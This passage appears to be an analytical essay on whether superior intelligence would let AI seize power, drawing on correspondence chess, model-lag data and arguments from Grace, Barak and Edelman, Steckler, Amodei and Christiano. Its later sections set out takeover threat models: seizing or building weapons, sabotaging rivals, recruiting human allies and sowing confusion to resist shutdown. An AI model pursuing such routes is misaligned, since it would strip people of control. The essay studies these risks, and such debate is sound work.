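Even Edwards's +2 score overstates the effect of skill. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of the two opponents he beat blundered, apparently through a clerical error in entering a move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly every game. The remaining 120 games of the final produced one ordinary win, by another player. Edwards had spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game, which ended in a draw.

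In the next final, Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because Dronov died during the tournament. The ten players who received those wins shared the title, half a point ahead of the six who had already drawn with Dronov. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and Tani notes with regret in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) that every one was a draw.

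The 16 surviving players of the 33rd final drew all 120 of their games with each other. If each game had a 2.5% chance of producing a winner, 120 straight draws would happen only about one time in twenty, so the true chance is probably lower. Even if the better player won every decisive game, a 2.5% rate would give that player an expected score of 51.25%, equivalent to a lead of about 9 Elo points.

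### Equal tools or a drawn game

Equal tools alone can't explain these results. Two equally matched beginners rarely draw, because both make mistakes and whoever makes the last one usually loses. When Wilhelm Steinitz beat Johannes Zukertort in the first world championship match, in 1886, 75% of their 20 games had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, under 25% of the slow games had one.

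Chess is probably also a draw with best play, but that isn't enough to prevent wins either, because Stockfish still beats amateurs. A final has almost no wins only when the players have similar tools and those tools are good enough to hold a draw against each other.

Changing the rules but not the players' engines could separate the two causes. In a 2022 discussion that began with Kaan's *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, the player Nigel Robson described a trial in which Black couldn't castle kingside but draws counted as wins for Black. Robson's early impression, based on only a few games, was that the stronger players would come out ahead. If so, players still differ in skill in ways that draws hide in ordinary correspondence chess.

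Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn and describes another remedy. In a 78-game test event that began in November 2025, a player who ends a drawn game with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one. Other organisers prefer to start games from lopsided openings. Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) discusses one such event, modelled on the engine championships.

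Lopsided openings produce winners in games between equal chess engines, but the winner will often be the engine that got the better side. Outside chess, too, luck matters more when skill is equal. So do money, territory, allies and an early start, because neither side can overcome the other's advantage in them by thinking better.

Many contests also cannot end in a draw. An election between two campaigns with equally good AI still puts someone in office, even if their efforts cancel out. Traders with equally good AI still split the market's gains, though their extra profits may vanish. Where a draw is possible and preserves the status quo, as when neither army can advance, equally good AI may mostly protect whoever already holds what is being contested.

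### How far behind the followers are

Correspondence chess players can all buy nearly the same engine. The best general AI systems are less evenly spread, because a few companies own them and sell access. But a rival with enough hardware need not fall further behind than the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

That limit is currently between four and ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier figure was three months, so the lag on this general measure has grown slightly.

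The lead in hacking seems to have shrunk. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 narrow tasks and found two leading Chinese open-weight models four and five months behind. Its internal tests in 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on a different measure of hacking ability.

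The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. UK AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind, but CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on a broader set of tasks and placed it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found lags of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

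All these figures compare released models, but OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. If a company works with a model for three months before releasing it, an outsider who relies on models four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the company. Keeping a model private also stops rivals from training their own systems on its answers. But rival developers have unreleased models too, so the gap between two companies needn't be wider than the gap between their released models.

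### Meek models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that diminishing returns to computing power will eventually leave even the biggest spenders with little advantage over developers of "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the research, describes the comparison between a leading model and a "meek" one. Both start with $1,000 of training. The leader's budget then grows 3.6-fold every year, while the meek model's stays at $1,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and algorithms double its effect every eight months, $1,000 buys either model four times as much effective computing as the year before. The leader's effective computing therefore grows 14.4-fold each year (4 × 3.6).

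Training reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but only down to a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. We can suppose that the avoidable error, meaning the part above the floor, halves with every hundredfold increase in effective computing.

| Year | Meek model's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
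| 3 | 53.5 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 1.8 | 10.6 | 7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 47 |

Gundlach and colleagues predict that the difference between the two models will grow for about three years and then shrink towards zero. As it shrinks, they expect that people will need longer and longer passages of text to tell the models apart, much as it takes thousands of hands to distinguish two good poker players.

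The ratio in the last column never stops growing, though, and for some purposes the ratio matters most. Someone who reads a single answer will hardly notice whether a model errs once in 1,000 steps or once in 10,000. But in a task of 5,000 steps that a single mistake would ruin, the first model almost always fails and the second succeeds about 61% of the time. A model's error in predicting text isn't its error rate in a task, so the table doesn't show how large such differences will be, but models that converge on one measure may not converge on another.

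Gundlach and colleagues recognise much of this. In a 2026 follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, they limit the convergence result to a few common measures, namely prediction error and benchmarks on which scores level off. The original work also excludes competitive games, where a side that keeps adding computing power might keep extending its lead until play is nearly perfect. Correspondence chess appears to have reached that point, but there is little sign that business or war has. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model holds for AI that learns from synthetic data instead of imitating human text.

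The lag of open-weight models is a poor test of the theory because their makers have substantial resources. CAISI (2026) reports that Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release, had a market value of $65 billion by July 2026.

The same growth rates give a rough idea of what chip controls can do. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, which limits how much computing power Chinese developers can buy. If effective computing per dollar grows fourfold a year, a rival with a fixed budget a tenth the size of the leader's would need about 20 months to match what the leader can train today. If it could rely only on cheaper hardware, without better algorithms, it would need more than six and a half years. Secrecy about methods may therefore protect a lead better than chip restrictions, if the rival can't discover the methods on its own.

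### What a six-month lead is worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that AI's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. For the best public models it had reached 27 hours. If a rival follows the same path some months later, then

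leader's horizon / rival's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

A six-month lag gives a ratio of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. That ratio stays constant as long as the trend continues, but the gap in hours keeps growing.

| | Leader | Rival six months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 8.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| In six months | 86 hours | 27 hours | 59 hours |
| In a year | 272 hours | 86 hours | 186 hours |

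A rival's lag can shrink in months while the gap in capability stays the same. In early 2025 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the leader's horizon was 2.2 times as long as that of a rival eight months behind. At the current pace, a rival only four months behind is at the same disadvantage.

How much a ratio of 3.2 matters depends on whether the rival can retry. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any hour of a task. Then if the leader completes a 27-hour task half the time, the rival completes it 11% of the time. If a reliable checker can pick out a success, six independent attempts give the rival about the same chance as one attempt gives the leader. In mathematics or programming, a rival could therefore make up for much of a six-month lag by spending more. In a negotiation or a military operation, the rival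 gets only one attempt, so its chance of success would remain 11%.

The calculation also assumes that the exponential trend will last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying models and one for the reasoning methods that arrived in late 2024. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. If capabilities did level off, followers would catch up and a six-month lead would soon give no advantage. METR's November figures show no sign of a plateau so far.

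### Whether a modest lead is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo used the Spanish conquests to argue that a small force can take over a large society. He also thinks that a modest lead in AI could give one project a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff, in which AI progresses over years and rivals are never far behind. Many people expect such an advantage only if AI improves explosively, so that one project leaves the rest behind within days.

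The case for this view is strongest if AI speeds up research in general. Six months of ordinary technological progress rarely decides a war. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and an army with weapons five years newer might well have an edge that its enemy couldn't match in time.

But the leader has to use the advantage before it expires. If new weapons take two years to build and test, a rival six months behind will have the same designs long before the leader fields its first weapons. The leader would be only six months ahead in deliveries, unless its AI also speeds up the factories. An attack through software could take days, so a short lead is more dangerous there. A lead is also more dangerous if the leader can use it to slow its rivals, for instance by sabotaging their computers, because the lead then stops being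 temporary. The leader may also have to overcome all its rivals together.

Grace argues that the people competing with an AI will have AI tools too, although those who imagine an AI outcompeting humanity often compare it with a person working unaided. An AI agent that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. Grace doesn't claim that people with tools will always keep up, only that a smaller gap would make any loss of human control slower and easier to prevent.

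Grace gives three reasons an independent AI might still do better than a person with an equivalent tool. Developers may be unable to build the tool without also creating an agent. An agent can fit every step to the final goal, while a tool handles only its part. And using one's own abilities is smoother than operating a device, as when someone multiplies in their head instead of using a calculator. This last advantage matters most for quick, minor tasks, because fetching a calculator adds little effort to a large financial decision.

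Correspondence chess supports Grace's argument about slow decisions. A person with an engine and days for each move can draw against anyone, and probably against any engine. In blitz, the same person would lose on time while copying the engine's moves. Decisions about whether to go to war or sign a treaty are usually more like correspondence chess, but defending a computer network against an automated attack is more like blitz.

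The chess players' success also depends on their engines looking for the best move for whoever is using them, which the players can take for granted. Edwards could once win by finding ideas that the engines couldn't, but he now thinks patient manoeuvring in fixed positions is perhaps the main hope left for human players. A person who contributes so little to the moves would have trouble noticing if the engine began to favour the other side. Grace points out that people who can't tell what an AI system is trying to do have good reason to prefer less capable help, but anyone who chooses it gives up some of the parity that the tools were supposed to provide.

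## The argument from luck-dominated domains to limits on AI's power

People usually gain power by winning elections, running companies or fighting wars, and in all three the more skilled side loses far more often than a chess grandmaster does against a club player. Some writers conclude that an AI much more intelligent than any person would still struggle to take control of the world. The argument needs four premises:

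1. People win power mainly in domains where returns to skill are flat.
2. Returns that are flat across the range of human ability stay flat above it.
3. Success in steep domains, such as mathematics, doesn't convert into power.
4. Running many copies of an AI at high speed doesn't change any of this.

If all four are true, no lead in intelligence alone would bring a decisive advantage, but the conclusion doesn't follow if even one is false. For example, an AI no better than a human politician at winning elections might still gain power by inventing a weapon or doing the work of a million officials at once.

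Hardly anyone defends the argument in exactly this form. Katja Grace and the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman each defend parts of it, and they provide most of the reasons for it.

### Intelligence among other advantages

Grace agrees that intelligence helps people gain power, but sees no reason to expect it to matter more than money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Many people who become very successful through mental ability, such as comedians and writers, do so by displaying it. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions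 about the world, less often become rich and famous.

An AI might also lack most of the other advantages. It may have no property, vote or wages, and people may distrust it because they can't tell what it is trying to do. Grace doesn't find this wholly reassuring, since a persuasive AI might talk people into handing over power.

These examples concern individuals competing within one society. Beckley's finding that richer countries tend to win battles suggests that technology and wealth matter more in competition between societies. Technology comes largely from research, where returns to skill can be steep. The premise that people win power in flat domains is therefore fairly plausible for an AI that acts like one ambitious person, but much less plausible for a system that does as much work as a whole country.

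### Barak and Edelman's two firms

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both firms gain a great deal from AI engineers, because people can judge a bridge design or software on its own merits. The firms differ in who sets strategy, and it may take years to tell whether a strategy works.

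The human executive follows advice that comes with a reason, such as selling a product at a loss to win market share. The AI executive can follow plans that no person could check, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman expect such plans to gain the AI firm little, because the world is too unpredictable for such elaborate calculations to be much use.

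They also expect AI to have trouble learning to make long plans. Suppose each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. A 10-step plan then succeeds about 60% of the time, but a 100-step plan succeeds only 0.6% of the time, so a system in training would almost never encounter a successful one. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which a company can't do. AI has since learned to complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but a corporate strategy runs for years.

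Their evidence from people is test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The table gives each group's average score, in standard deviations above the mean for all men tested, and its average earnings in Swedish kronor.

| Occupation | Score above the mean | Yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
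| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. No group could meet that standard on the army's test, because its scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a group in which everyone got the top mark would average only two standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, as one would expect if large firms valued intelligence more. But doctors score higher than the heads of large firms and earn a third as much, so other qualities must matter a lot in becoming the head of one.

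A bigger weakness of the thought experiment is that the AI firm could win without brilliant long-term plans, by making thousands of ordinary decisions quickly and correcting its mistakes early. Suppose the human executive's AI advisers make 1,000 proposals a day, and the executive has time to judge 20. If the other 980 wait, the executive's firm falls behind, and if they go ahead without the executive, AI is already running most of the firm.

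### How narrow the human range is

Salaries and test scores can only show how people compare with one another. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that the absolute range of human ability is very small. People's reaction times differ only slightly, and most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Yet Gwern thinks these small differences strongly affect who becomes rich, does important research or succeeds in politics.

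Gwern and Grace could both be right about the facts. Whether an extra $18,500 a year is a poor return depends on how far apart in skill the two people being compared are. It is a poor return if an IQ of 130 is most of the way to the best possible mind, but it could be a very good one if the whole human range is a tiny part of the range of possible skill.

Assuming that returns stay flat means extending the line through the human data. At $18,500 for every 30 IQ points, a mind 300 points above average would earn an extra $185,000 a year. That would be a strange prediction for a mind that could do a research institute's work in an afternoon, but the salary data neither support it nor rule it out.

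Grace replies that people are not nearly identical in ability. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 Elo points, while guesses at the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997, so crossing the human range took about four decades. In 2017, Scott Alexander contrasted this slow progress with the claim that the distance from a dull person to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a person. He considered several explanations for the mismatch but did not settle on one.

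The chess figures mostly cover skill levels below the best humans, but the argument about AI depends on how far skill can rise above them. In chess that distance is fairly modest. Stockfish's rating of about 3,550 is nearly 700 points above Carlsen's peak, or a third of Grace's human range, and perfect play may not be much higher. In arithmetic, by contrast, a $10 calculator far outperforms everyone alive. Nobody knows how much better than the best human an AI could be at running a company or a political campaign.

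Whether returns stay flat also depends on why they are flat among people. More intelligence can't overcome pure chance, but if people do equally well because they all have limited time and can read only a fraction of the relevant documents, a system without those limits could do much better. Elections, markets and wars involve both chance and shared human limits, so returns probably stay flat in some parts of these domains and not in others.

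### Brains, species and culture

Gwern extends the comparison beyond humans, giving a house mouse 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as good at catching mice, which suggests diminishing returns. A human has about 113 times as many as a cat, and humans have reshaped the planet and driven many other species to extinction. Gwern concludes that diminishing returns to brainpower can still lead to an enormous difference in power.

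Grace points out that more intelligent animals don't reliably control less intelligent ones. Elephants, for example, don't control gnats. Elephants also have about three times as many neurons as people, although they use many of them to run their large bodies.

Grace's main reply is that humans are powerful because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A genius called Alice in the Stone Age might work all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person called Bob in 21st-century America can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has far more power, but it comes from the intelligence of millions of other people.

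Barak and Edelman make a similar point about science. They estimate very roughly that the world economy has grown 10,000-fold because of the scientific revolution, although human brains have hardly changed since people were hunter-gatherers. They compare this to computing, where a simple machine that passes a certain threshold can carry out any computation that a more complex one can, given enough time and memory. If language took humans past a similar threshold, there may be no second leap that would put AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

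But a machine that can compute the same things as another may still be a billion times slower, which would matter a great deal in a contest. The case from culture is strong evidence that individual brainpower doesn't explain human dominance, but much weaker evidence that people are safe from AI, because an AI can learn from most of what humanity has written. Grace guesses that AI will easily beat people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. If humans got ahead of other apes by sharing discoveries, copies of an AI that can pass on everything they learn might have more of that advantage.

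AI might still lack knowledge that people gain by working together, or that exists only in the layout of a factory. It would also need people's permission to own things, sign contracts and hold office. Grace expects AI companies' owners to receive most of the income from their systems' work. If that happens, an AI could make its owners very powerful without gaining much power itself.

### Turning discoveries into power

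The atomic bomb is an obvious case in which success in a steep domain became power. Physicists discovered that a chain reaction was possible, and within a few years the United States had a weapon no other country could match. But Grace notes that the Manhattan Project still needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists who ever lived. The discovery gave power to a government that already had money, land and workers.

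Cryptography could need much less equipment. It protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve, so a purely mathematical discovery can have immediate consequences. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

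On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards, which are newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the US government and were withholding their methods. They also moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

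Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets the announcement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

These discoveries changed what governments and companies did within months, so success in mathematics does have some effect on power. But the discoverers didn't gain control over anyone. They disclosed that the weaknesses existed, which gave everybody else a reason to move to safer methods. A discoverer who kept quiet might have gained much more, but only until somebody else found the same weakness or the targets changed their systems. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such an advantage may not last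 long.

People who want to use a discovery also have to know that it is real. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can easily check a complete attack, like the one on the weaker version of HAWK, by running the code. A subtler speed-up, like the AES result, is harder to confirm, even with a formal proof.

AI's skill at finding software flaws has also turned into power only partly. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

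If that percentage stays constant as the total number of flaws grows, the number exploited will grow too. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found much slower growth in exploited flaws, so the real increase may be smaller. The percentage is also a poor guide to what one very capable attacker could do, since a single flaw in the right place may be enough. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

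### From computers to armies

An AI could control a country's computers without controlling the country. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, considers three ways an AI might overcome a modern military: seizing existing weapons, building its own, or persuading or threatening leaders into ordering their forces not to fight. Steckler commanded a company with about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

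Military equipment generally needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet. It also changes slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler doesn't think any one obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that a takeover is improbable because an AI would have to overcome so many.

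This reasoning depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose the three routes are independent, each has four steps, and an AI has a 50% chance at each step. It would complete any one route about 6% of the time, and at least one of the three about 18% of the time. With an 80% chance at each step, it would complete at least one route about 79% of the time. A long chain of obstacles protects people well against a moderately capable AI, but it also makes returns to further skill steep. These numbers are invented, and some obstacles, such as a locked helicopter hangar, may hardly depend on skill.

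### Many copies working fast

Anyone with the hardware can copy a program, which isn't possible with a good general or chief executive. Gwern points out that it takes more than 15 years to train a Go champion, who is one of millions of children who try the game, while an equally strong program can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy a file. Millions or billions of AIs no cleverer than people could therefore transform society through numbers alone.

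In an August 2026 interview with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a more extreme possibility, in which human-level AI quickly leads to tens of billions of systems that each surpass the top experts in every field. Patel has long been sceptical of this outcome.

Grace agrees that the total amount of thinking matters. A group of AIs whose combined ability slightly exceeds von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, but one with the ability of a million human civilisations probably could. Grace objects that people rarely say which of these they mean, or how much of the AIs' thinking would go towards gaining power instead of the work people assigned them.

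If 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project for three years, they put in 300,000 years of work. A million AIs that each worked ten times as fast as a person would do as much in 11 days. But most of that work was building and running plants, which the AIs couldn't do without machines or human workers.

Copies also help in domains that depend on luck, if the contests are small and numerous. A person who won 51% of negotiations and held one a day would need nearly 19 years for a 95% chance of winning more than they lost. With the same edge, 1,000 copies of an AI, each negotiating once a day, could reach that chance in a week. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their results may not be independent. The advantage also doesn't extend to rare, large contests such as presidential elections, because adding copies doesn't create more of them.

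Grace observes that corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability, yet people don't usually expect them to end human control. This might seem to show that superhuman amounts of thinking are safe, so anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous has to explain the difference. One possible explanation, which Grace mentions, is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. An organisation made of AI copies might lack that restraint.

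### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed thinking about these limits in terms of the marginal return to intelligence. In economics, the marginal return to labour or land is how much one more unit adds when everything else stays fixed. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes.

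*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists Amodei's five limiting factors:

- Experiments and other events in the outside world take time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are inherently complex and hard to predict.
- People may resist a change, or may have to stay involved in it.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Luck comes mostly from missing data and complexity. The other factors can make returns flat even where chance plays little part. Cleverer designers can't shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Drug development and weather forecasting might both sit somewhere in the middle of Mauboussin's continuum, but a drug company would gain from faster trials and a forecaster from better measurements.

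To calculate the effect of waiting, suppose a project takes ten years, divided between thinking and waiting for things such as experiments and construction, and AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast.

| Thinking | Waiting | Total with AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 1 year | 1.09 years | 9.2 times |
| 5 years | 5 years | 5.05 years | 2.0 times |
| 1 year | 9 years | 9.01 years | 1.1 times |

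Even faster thinking would add almost nothing in any of these cases. Mathematics involves unusually little waiting, which helps explain why AI has advanced so far there.

Amodei expects these limits to weaken over time. An intelligent system might design an experiment that produces the same result in half the time, or replace some experiments with simulations. In the middle row of the table, halving the waiting time would raise the overall speed-up from 2.0 times to about 3.9. The limits set by physical laws would remain, but many others might weaken, so returns that look flat over one year could be steep over ten years.

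The five factors are a better guide than a single scale from luck to skill, because they identify what an AI would need besides intelligence. They are harder to use, however, because nobody has measured them the way statisticians have measured luck in sport.

The limits Amodei describes also don't imply that AI is safe. A system could be too limited to cure every disease within a year and still be capable enough to do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower improvement in AI's capabilities and lists losing control of AI systems among the risks.

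### Takeover warnings in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of an AI takeover in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even the American president would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He puts the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

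In an interview later that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano was asked about the coming year. He said that the risk of a takeover looked more like 10% than 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence at roughly one in three if development didn't slow down. Both figures are personal judgements. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. The speed of recent progress is therefore new evidence for the dates, but much weaker evidence for the claim that superior intelligence would lead to control.

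Christiano mainly rejects the premise that returns stay flat above the human range. He expects systems that are much better than people at almost everything, including the messy tasks at which today's cleverest people have only a small edge. According to Patel's summary, Christiano also thinks people would have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Barak and Edelman disagree because they expect unpredictability to limit any long-term planner. Grace is less certain than either side, and concluded in 2022 that the risk was a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely to come true.

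Steckler's disagreement with Christiano is more about how easily an AI could turn cognitive skill into physical force. Steckler thinks even an AI that was superhuman at every task on a computer would struggle to do this, since armed forces take decades to replace their equipment. If that is right, a takeover within three years could hardly depend on fleets of autonomous weapons that nobody has built yet.

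*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that an AI could instead recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Soldiers who can start a helicopter by hand are a good defence against hackers, but they are less useful if they can't tell whose orders to follow.
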